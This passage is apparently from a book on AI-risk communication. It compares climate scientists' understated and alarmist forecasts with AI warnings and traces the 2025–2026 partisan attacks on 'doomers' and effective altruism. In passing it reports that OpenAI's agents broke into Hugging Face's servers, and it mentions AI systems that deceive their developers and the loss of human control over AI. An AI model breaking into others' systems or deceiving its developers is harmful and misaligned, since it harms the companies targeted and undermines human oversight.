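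Someone warning about AI would find this advice harder to follow. Other scientists could rerun the TTAPS calculations with better models, and within three years they had a more moderate forecast. Researchers have no agreed model of an AI takeover, so one who overstates the chance of a takeover may go uncorrected for much longer, and critics who call her alarmist can't prove it with a calculation.

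## Climate science: understated projections and charges of alarmism

Climate scientists have made specific forecasts since the late 1980s, so people can compare their warnings with what happened. The record supports complaints of both understatement and alarmism. Official reports underestimated how fast the sea would rise, partly because they left out what scientists couldn't calculate. But many researchers also presented an extreme carbon emissions scenario as the expected future.

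### Hansen and the missing ice

The NASA climate scientist James Hansen had to defend his views in a lawsuit by carmakers against California's air regulator. He had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen couldn't, although the relevant scientists had sounded deeply concerned in conversations and emails. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) blames "scientific reticence" for the difference between what they said privately and publicly.

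In the late 1980s, James Hansen told Congress that greenhouse gases had started a period of strong warming, and *Science* ran an article called "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Scientists at a conference told its reporter that most of them would say in a secret ballot that the warming was probably there. They were bothered that a scientist was telling Congress things they were "reluctant to say ourselves". A friend of Hansen's read the article and took it to mean that Hansen had been wrong.

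Hansen thought that caution helped scientists' careers. In 1978 John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist gained more authority than Mercer did, and he believed that cautious scientists also won more research money. The US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund Hansen's own group and criticised his 1981 paper on the effects of burning fossil fuels. Hansen admitted that his view was subjective and that he couldn't see how to prove it.

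His main example was a report published that year by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. It projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The IPCC's scientists could calculate fairly well how much seawater expands as it warms, and how much ice melts from mountain glaciers and from the surface of the ice sheets. But they couldn't calculate how much faster the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea, so they assumed this flow would stay roughly constant.

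According to *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013), the authors could instead have used the existing ice-sheet models and explained their faults, published several rough estimates side by side, or described their range as a probable minimum. Richard Alley, a lead author, said that many people wanted them to extrapolate, "but we dug our heels in", because they didn't know enough to give an answer. Several authors later told interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time.

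The report stated what it had left out, but many news stories announced that the IPCC had reduced its forecast. Within a few years, individual scientists were publishing estimates as high as two metres. Calling the range a probable minimum would have required no new calculation and would have warned readers that the omitted ice was likely to raise the figure.

Hansen's complaint could be right even if his own forecast was too high. To illustrate how quickly ice loss might grow, he supposed that the ice sheets would raise sea level by 1 centimetre between 2005 and 2015 and that this contribution would double every decade, for a total of about 5 metres by 2095. He conceded that he couldn't prove the ten-year doubling. Early figures wouldn't have tested it well, because only 7 centimetres of the rise would come by 2035 and three-quarters would come after 2075.

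### Comparing projections with measurements

Brysse and her colleagues collected earlier studies that had checked IPCC projections against what happened.

| Subject | IPCC projection | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | A rise of less than 2 mm a year (2001 report) | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Global temperature | A range of possible warming (2001 report) | 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the range |
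| Arctic sea ice in summer | A range of possible losses (2007 report) | Less ice in 2007 than in the worst case |

The IPCC had also left thawing permafrost out of all its projections, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tended to err "on the side of least drama".

The pattern has exceptions. In 2008 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. found that the IPCC's first report had forecast too much warming and sea level rise. Later temperature forecasts were about right. Much of the case for understatement therefore comes from ice and sea level, and some of the studies that Brysse and colleagues cite used overlapping data, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The comparisons also mostly concern the IPCC's volumes on physical science. Its 2007 volume on impacts badly overstated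 one risk, claiming that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035. The IPCC withdrew that claim in 2010.

Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern to the qualities scientists admire in each other, such as restraint, objectivity and a lack of emotion. Scientists look gullible or hysterical if they predict a disaster that doesn't happen, but merely careful if they miss one that does. They therefore require more evidence for dramatic results than for dull ones. Standard statistical tests also guard more strictly against false alarms than against missed effects. Rudner's argument about inductive risk would reverse that priority wherever missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm.

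If this explanation is right, we would expect scientists to resist dramatic claims even when those claims have no political consequences. In the 1980s, for example, many geologists disliked the theory that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. The palaeontologist Dale Russell thought his colleagues preferred whichever explanation caused "minimum astonishment".

Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, came closest to admitting that scientists softened their estimates. He told the researchers in 2009 that for many IPCC scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in the report. He attributed this to the "crying wolf principle", that people stop believing anyone who raises the alarm too often. But this is one man's account, and he was best known for his work on ozone.

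RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, questions both Hansen and Brysse, arguing that their examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. This fits the sea-level case well, because the IPCC left out the one part it couldn't model. On that reading the IPCC hadn't softened anything, since softening has to be deliberate, but a coastal planner who built a wall for 59 centimetres of sea-level rise would still have been misled.

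AI researchers can easily make this mistake. A witness may give fraud nine pages and extinction half a sentence simply because they have figures only for fraud.

### Did the attacks change how scientists spoke?

Opponents of climate policy, as well as scientists' own habits, may have contributed to the understatement. For years, these opponents said that the science was too uncertain to justify action. *Seepage*, a 2015 paper by Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, proposed that scientists who argued against this claim, and knew it was wrong, still began to adopt some of its language and assumptions.

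*Seepage* suggests three psychological reasons. The first is stereotype threat, in which people change their behaviour for fear of confirming a stereotype, here that of the alarmist scientist. The second is pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what most others think, for example because a minority is very loud. The third is the third-person effect, the belief that propaganda works on other people but not on oneself. Scientists who believed that the public was falling for an argument might take it more seriously than it deserved.

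The paper's example is the "hiatus", a period of about 15 years in which surface temperatures seemed to rise more slowly. Opponents said that global warming had stopped. Scientists knew it hadn't, but many wrote papers about the "hiatus" or "pause" as if it needed an explanation beyond ordinary variation. The researchers say in a University of Bristol statement, *How climate science denial affects the scientific community*, that borrowing from opponents in this way led scientists "to overstate uncertainty and under-communicate knowledge".

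Other scientists disagreed about whether this had happened. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"* quotes Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist in Texas, as saying that the results "strike a chord with me". It also replies to a long critique by Richard Betts, who led climate impacts work at the UK's Met Office.

Scientists might have written the papers on the hiatus even without the attacks, because they improve their models by studying where the models differ from measurements. Demonstrating seepage would require knowing what they would have written if nobody had attacked them. Brysse and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Seepage*, doubt that political pressure explains most of the understatement. They point out that IPCC authors come from all over the world, while the fiercest attacks were American, and that the understatement began before many of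 the attacks. They think outside pressure mainly reinforced a caution that scientists already had.

### The extreme scenario that became "business as usual"

How much the world warms depends on how much carbon people emit, which nobody can predict from physics, so climate modellers work from scenarios. In 2011 researchers published one called RCP8.5, in which annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. It leads to warming of about 4.5°C.

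*On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, explains that the scenario was intended as a worst case. It came from around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy, and others with much lower emissions were equally plausible. But the energy researchers who wrote the scenarios communicated badly with the climate scientists who used them, and many people came to describe RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning the future to expect if governments did nothing more.

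This went on for a long time. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes the president of the US National Academy of Sciences and a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, who wrote in 2021 that the description "remains 100% accurate". By then, other researchers had questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters had asked scientists in a January 2020 *Nature* commentary to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Hausfather thought that about 3°C of warming was a better description of business as usual.

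*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the scenario by arguing that it matched total past emissions to within 1% and was the best match for stated policies up to the middle of the century. This defence was weak because some milder scenarios fitted recent emissions better, and a scenario that closely matches the past can still be wrong after 2050, when most of the projected coal boom would occur.

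Others worried about how people would use the correction. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that a *Wall Street Journal* article dismissing the need for rapid cuts in emissions had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think it would change much of substance. Mann had cause for concern, but if 3°C was the better estimate, scientists who kept saying 4.5°C to prevent misuse would have been inflating their stated estimate.

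The argument over the scenario itself ended in April 2026, when Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, which set out the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment. They wrote that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible", citing falling renewable energy costs, climate policy and recent emissions. Their new high scenario has, by Pielke's calculation, about 71 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2100, compared with 128 billion in the old one. They also dropped some very low scenarios because emissions hadn't fallen fast enough.

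Pielke says that tens of thousands of papers used "impossible futures" and that policies built on them have "a foundation of sand". He is right that the field was slow to correct an error that mattered. But Van Vuuren and colleagues called the old scenario implausible, not impossible. They describe plausibility as a subjective judgement and decline to give probabilities. Many of the older papers are still useful for learning what 3°C or 4°C of warming would do. Hausfather and colleagues estimate 2.8°C of warming by 2100 in the new medium scenario, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 2.1 to 3.7°C and about a 2% chance of 4°C or more.

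Treating RCP8.5 as the expected future can also make climate policy look too successful, because it implies that expected warming has fallen by 1.7°C, from 4.5°C to 2.8°C. Hausfather and colleagues think the average of the old no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C, is a fairer starting point, so policy and technology have probably lowered expected warming by only 0.7°C.

### Deadlines

Warnings tied to a date can cause similar trouble. On 3 February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. They had found high levels of the chemical that destroys ozone, but a hole also requires very cold weather. The late winter was warm, and no hole appeared. Brysse and colleagues report that the *Washington Times* called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic", and that NASA decided to issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A comparable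 hole did open over the Arctic in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell.

NASA's scientists had said "could", and their chemistry was sound. They might have fared better by putting the condition first: "If the cold lasts into March, we expect severe ozone loss."

In 2018 the IPCC reported that to keep warming to 1.5°C, the world would need to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Some campaigners and politicians turned this into "12 years to save the planet". The IPCC hadn't forecast that anything would end that year, but its critics can still quote the slogan against it in 2030.

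### How one field can make both errors

Different people work on different steps of a climate forecast. The scientists who wrote the IPCC's sea-level chapter had to agree on a text, and each could object to anything they thought speculative. Groups like that tend to leave out the extremes. Researchers studying crops or floods usually took an emissions scenario from someone else, and an extreme scenario gave larger effects that were easier to detect and report.

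The two errors don't reliably cancel out. Suppose the world is heading for 2.8°C of warming and the sea rises 20 centimetres per degree, for a total of 56 centimetres. (These sea-level numbers are invented.) A study assumes 4.5°C but leaves out half the ice, so it counts only 10 centimetres per degree and forecasts 45. The total is fairly close, but a government that uses the study to decide whether to prevent one degree of warming will think doing so avoids 10 centimetres of sea-level rise when it avoids 20.

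An estimate of AI risk can go wrong in the same way. Marta's 9% came partly from a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2040 and a 30% chance of losing control of it. If the correct figures were 30% and 60% respectively, her 9% would still be right, but she would tell a legislator that superintelligence, if built, has a 15% chance of killing everyone, when the correct figure was 30%. Someone could fairly call her alarmist about the timing and complacent about the danger.

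### The charge of alarmism in 2025 and 2026

The US government has made heavy use of the RCP8.5 error. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, report that a White House order of May 2025, "Restoring gold-standard science", listed the scenario as one example of the previous government's misleading use of science. The administration also commissioned a "critical assessment" of climate science that year. Carbon Brief, a specialist climate publication, counted more than 100 false or misleading claims in it.

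In October 2025 Bill Gates, who has put large sums into clean energy, published a memo that criticised a "doomsday" view of climate change. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, especially in poor countries, but wouldn't end humanity. He thought the doomsday view led people to focus too much on near-term emissions targets and too little on health and farming. President Trump responded by declaring victory over the climate "hoax" and falsely claiming that Gates had admitted he was wrong.

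Trump did the same with the new scenarios, posting on 16 May 2026 that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC doesn't develop or own the scenarios and has never called any of them wrong, and that the world is still on course for 2.5 to 3°C of warming. Hausfather, who co-wrote the factcheck, had a stake in the argument, since Van Vuuren and colleagues cite his 2020 commentary. Several right-leaning outlets repeated the claim that the scenario was the IPCC's.

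These episodes show that opponents will quote both exaggerations and honest corrections, but they don't show that milder language would have protected anyone. Brysse and colleagues observe that accusations of alarmism became more frequent after the IPCC published its cautious sea-level range in 2007. Other events, such as the 2009 theft of emails from British climate scientists, probably contributed, but the caution evidently didn't prevent the accusations.

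In the autumn of 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank close to the Democrats, advised them not to say "climate change" and to talk about the cost of energy instead. Polls showing that voters care more about their bills than about climate change support this advice as a way to win elections. The polls can't show whether politicians who follow it will cut emissions, and it is too early to tell from their records. Experiments on climate messages can test how wording changes opinions, but not whether it leads a legislature to act.

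### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI researchers face several of the same pressures as climate scientists. They too can say things in private that they won't say in public, their estimates can lose the conditions attached to them, and opponents can call them alarmist whatever they say. Trump has already compared warnings about AI with warnings about the climate.

But climate scientists could check their projections against measurements. By 2007, satellites and tide gauges had shown that a 2001 projection of sea level rise was too low. Nobody can check Marta's 9% this way. Researchers can test only the early steps of the scenario behind it, for example by watching for AI systems that deceive their developers. Hansen's doubling ice loss shows how such early results can mislead, because forecasts of 5 metres and half a metre would look much the same for the first few decades.

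Climate scientists' excessive caution is not a good reason to conclude that AI researchers are probably too cautious as well. Brysse and colleagues found this pattern mainly in large assessments that had to reach a consensus, in a field with well-understood physics. Most published p(doom) figures come from individuals, some of whom work for AI companies or campaign against them, and worried people may be more willing to give a number, so the figures could be too high or too low.

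Climate and AI forecasts also both depend on how people respond to them. Van Vuuren and colleagues partly credit climate policy for making the highest emissions implausible, while Pielke denies that policy or cheap renewables contributed much. Both sides can cite records of coal use and solar panel prices. If governments restrict AI and no disaster follows, people will have the same argument about whether the warnings were exaggerated or effective, with much less evidence to settle it.

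## How "doomer" became a partisan label in the United States

President Trump's comparison of AI warnings with climate warnings tied concern about AI risk to one political party. In 2023, witnesses in Washington who mentioned human extinction mostly had to worry about sounding strange, but by late 2026 they also had to worry that some listeners would see them as political opponents.

### From "safety" to "opportunity"

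"Doomer" was a label for pessimists about oil supplies and the climate before people applied it to AI. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Amodei and Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both parties took an interest, and that September the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models. In November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute to test new models.

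The mood had changed by 11 February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told other governments at a later summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

Three days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

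The British government said that its institute would concentrate on crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and would stop working on bias. But the staff kept studying how people might lose control of AI, so some of the institute's work stayed the same despite the new name. The new American name included neither "safety" nor "security", and Lutnick presented the change as relief from regulation. People in either country who still said "AI safety" were now using a term that their own government had given up.

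### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI wasn't genuine and that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured it. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Sacks as alleging a $1 billion plot by billionaires from the effective altruism movement.

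Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her count, these donors have together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave by far the most.

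Sacks called the money for work on AI risk "propaganda money", and Weiss-Blatt agrees with him that the movement is "top down" and not grassroots. But money for studying or reducing a risk can pay for much more than publicity, and Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at AI companies.

As evidence that the propaganda had worked, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this to show what American donors achieved. Sacks also weakened the argument himself two months later at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as saying that optimism about AI is a lot lower "in Western countries" generally. A campaign aimed at Americans would be an odd explanation for low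 optimism across the West. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in support of effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people's fears were about cheating, bias and job losses, which weren't the fears the billionaires talked about.

The funding is real, and Open Philanthropy didn't deny it, saying that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks. A legislative aide who learns that five witnesses depend on the same donor has some reason to count them as fewer than five independent opinions, just as Marta's colleague shouldn't have counted his own view twice. But sharing a donor doesn't make the witnesses' arguments any better or worse.

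At Davos, Sacks also broadened the charge. He said he feared a "fit of pessimism" that would make America lose the AI race. His examples were the prospect of 1,200 different state laws on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on building data centres. A person could support either for reasons unrelated to extinction.

Anonymous accounts also spread the word "doomer". *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links one such page, "Doomers are dumb", to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes strict AI rules. The page appeared on X in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI, a group with ties to the network, filed its founding papers. In October, around the time the group began campaigning publicly, the page switched from general jokes to relentless posts about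 AI. The timing alone would not prove a link.

Some administration officials disagreed with Sacks. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, officials spent months preparing an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. In a last-minute call in May 2026, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it. This surprised and displeased Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system.

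### September 2026

The campaign against "doomers" became official policy messaging within days of blunt warnings in September 2026. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, and on 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, or "pace", its work on the most advanced models. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slower pace.

Shares in chipmakers fell, and on Monday 14 September Trump began to attack the idea of AI risk. Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, reports that he called it a hoax like "RUSSIA RUSSIA RUSSIA" and global warming, and said that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The same day, he told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over." Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, writes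 that the administration's case rested on the race with China.

In another post, quoted by Mother Jones, Trump wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world, and that data centres are bad for your neighbourhood, "are the same people" who had predicted that climate change would end the world. He called them revolutionaries for an evil cause and hinted that they worked for someone hostile to the United States. His description also covers people who object to data centres for purely local reasons, such as a farmer worried about her water supply.

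The Pentagon singled out effective altruism. One of its X accounts posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that on 16 September a linked account announced that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Another post read "No dooming." Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. In a separate appearance, he spoke of "death-cult-like philosophies" and a coordinated campaign to scare people into decisions that would help established AI companies.

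By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an administration effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The Pentagon already had a grievance because Anthropic had refused earlier that year to let the military use its models without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by mocking "defective altruism".

Sympathetic newspapers and businessmen joined in. The *New York Post* called effective altruists "woke elitists" and globalists. It then ran a story about Nate Soares' partner, a sex writer, that barely mentioned Soares' book on superintelligence. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military, likened the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

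In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it with the president in mind. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and named Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, among the people who built the network. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying any of them directly to Dario Amodei.

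Both Amodeis say they aren't effective altruists, but they have ties to the movement. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, once shared a home with Dario Amodei and is now married to Daniela. Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic.

Effective altruists were convenient opponents for Trump. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. Some have argued for open borders, and many work on AI safety at the leading companies. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement, at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he replies with GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will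 save more than 340,000 lives. The estimate is a good defence of the movement's charity work, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published the most detailed version of the funding charge that autumn. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* bases its claim of a "premeditated effort" largely on careers, donations and friendships. For example, two nonprofits helped organise a July letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development, and one of their leaders had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016. The article shows that many of the people knew each other and had the same funders. But the letter followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the campaigners did not arrange, and people who had worried about such an event for years would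 naturally respond quickly.

### Critics on the right

Many Republicans wanted AI rules throughout this period. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for years. Two months later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to make companies submit their most advanced models for government testing before release, partly to look for signs that people could lose control of them. Bove mentions Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, who called for more limits on data centres that December.

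Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter in May 2026 asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new AI models before their release. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists were involved in the origins of Humans First, the group behind the letter, and that this led some of Trump's allies to suspect an "astroturf" campaign, one that hides its rich backers behind ordinary supporters.

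Religious critics of AI start from different worries. In his first days as pope, in May 2025, Leo XIV named AI as a challenge to human dignity, justice and labour. Vance, who had dismissed hand-wringing in Paris, later told a Christian podcast that some uses of AI carry "really, really weird spiritual dark energy", according to Formosa Deportiva's *As White House shields the AI gold rush*. He wasn't talking about a machine takeover, but nobody at the Pentagon called him a doomer, even though his remark would sound at least as odd in a committee hearing as a p(doom) of 20%.

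### Critics on the left

Trump's attacks on a speaker may not win her support from the left. Futrelle, in *The Nation*, ridicules Trump's campaign but considers the excesses of effective altruism "far worse" than doomerism. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. These critics follow a line of criticism that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out in 2023, when they coined "TESCREAL" for a group of overlapping beliefs about humanity's technological future, including effective altruism.

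Others object to the extinction research in particular. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) compares AI with drones, which governments regulated through a long and boring process with the help of experienced aviation engineers. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the money had gone instead to eccentric bloggers who feared that superintelligent dogs would grow thumbs and fly drones into people. She wants AI regulated like other technologies, but not by people preoccupied with extinction.

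The comparison is unfair in one respect, because no dog has ever flown a drone, whereas OpenAI's agents did break into another company's servers. Still, a Democratic aide who shares Greenwood's view could support every rule Ruth asks for and resent hearing about extinction. Some Democrats with money in the industry are just as hostile. One donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit".

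Much of the left's suspicion, and some of the right's, is a response to executives who both warn about AI and build it. Scribner reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so donors accused of spreading fear of AI also helped pay for its development. Michael's claim that the warnings benefit established companies could also have appeared in a left-wing magazine.

### The midterm elections and after

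Anyone who hoped that voters would settle the argument in November got a muddled answer. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping to shape key races. Two rival groups had spent heavily on AI policy. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

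| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules |
| Backers include | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Winners among candidates it backed | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future has the better overall record, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Stan (2026) says in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs bet most on the race of Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. Its biggest disappointment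 came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost a Democratic primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him.

The two groups didn't divide neatly by party. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that each supported a Democrat in a primary, and that both mostly withdrew from direct support for candidates in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October a backlash in both parties was also forcing AI super PACs to change tactics.

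Extinction was at most a small part of this. Democrats such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned on data centres, and a strong national swing carried candidates who hadn't emphasised AI. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* warns against reading too much into local votes to restrict data centres. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The Cato Institute favours free markets and dislikes such bans, but its point is sound, because a vote on zoning is weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence.

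The result may still make the label more partisan. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus, wants the new Democratic majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey has promised subpoenas. A Republican office that hears a warning about AI in 2027 may connect it with Democratic investigations.

Effective altruists found some benefit in their notoriety. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as saying on 9 November that people were now curious to learn about the movement. Amodei didn't retreat either, and by early December he had published a second essay on slowing frontier AI development, with five proposals for what AI legislation should contain, as Zvi notes in *AI #197*.

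### Do voters divide the way politicians do?

Polls suggest that voters are less divided than the politicians' language would lead one to expect.

| Date | What people said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited | 50% of Republicans, 51% of Democrats | Pew Research Center |
| September 2026 | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% of Americans | Forlini |
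| September 2026 | They oppose an AI data centre in their community | 65% of Americans, 52% of Republicans | Formosa Deportiva |
| November 2026 | AI will harm society more than it helps | Two-thirds of voters | NDTV Profit |
| November 2026 | AI and data centres were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote | 56% of voters | Daily Caller News Foundation |

Only the 63% figure is about the end of humanity, and it covers all respondents, so it doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats differ on that question. It is high enough that many Republicans must have agreed. "At least a moderate risk" is also vague, since one person might mean 2% by it and another 40%.

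The data centre figures do show a party gap, with 52% of Republicans opposed compared with 65% of people nationally. But most Republicans were still on the side that Trump had just called a conspiracy. The House, whose members have to face those voters, passed a bill to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need by 417 votes to 3 on the day the poll came out.

Forlini writes that opposition to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. We can't tell whether the campaign backfired or failed to outweigh the news about AI systems breaking into companies. Either way, the label doesn't seem to have persuaded most of the public that the worry is foolish. Legislators might respond to the label anyway, because they depend on party leaders and donors as well as voters.

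### What people mean by "doomer"

Sacks, Trump and the Pentagon were not all attacking the same thing, although listeners could easily have thought so.

| Attack | What it was aimed at |
|---|---|
| Sacks on X, November 2025 | Groups with money from effective altruist donors |
| Sacks at Davos, January 2026 | State AI laws and limits on data centres |
| Trump's posts, September 2026 | Belief in an AI takeover, and opposition to data centres |
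| Michael on Fox News, September 2026 | Belief in extinction, and the lobbying behind it |
| The White House memo, September 2026 | A movement with unpopular views on animals, foreigners and digital minds |

The word "doomer" is useful to opponents of regulation partly because it combines a belief about extinction, a funding network and support for regulation. Evidence bears on whether the belief is true, but the network may exist either way. People can support regulation without holding the belief or belonging to the network, as Greenwood and DeSantis show. Because the label combines all three, someone who asks for an audit law can end up having to answer for Bankman-Fried's fraud.

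Ruth can at least work out what a senator means when he calls her a doomer. If he means that she thinks AI could kill everyone, the label is rude but accurate, and she can explain her reasons. If he means that effective altruists pay her salary, he is entitled to a straight answer about who does. If he means that she wants to stop a data centre in his state, he may be confusing her with people who do.

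### Would softer language have helped?

Amodei is the most informative case because he had tried to avoid the label. In January 2026 he publicly criticised doomerism and asked for sober language about risk. He had denied belonging to the effective altruism movement and often praised AI's benefits. By September, Trump's allies were presenting him as the face of doomerism anyway.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk called for roughly the same slowdown as Amodei that month but were treated more gently. Curi and Caputo report that people around Trump saw Amodei as the chief spokesman for AI safety and as an easy target because of his politics. Musk had once been among the most vocal in warning about AI, but he put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, much of it to help Republicans. Anthropic, Amodei's company, had fought the Pentagon over a contract. These differences explain the choice of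 target better than the wording of the four men's statements does.

The treatment of data centre opponents is further evidence that mild language offers little protection. Most of them talk about water and electricity bills, yet Trump accused them of being part of the same conspiracy as people who fear extinction. Humans First made its case in language that Trump's own supporters liked, but people became suspicious of its origins instead.

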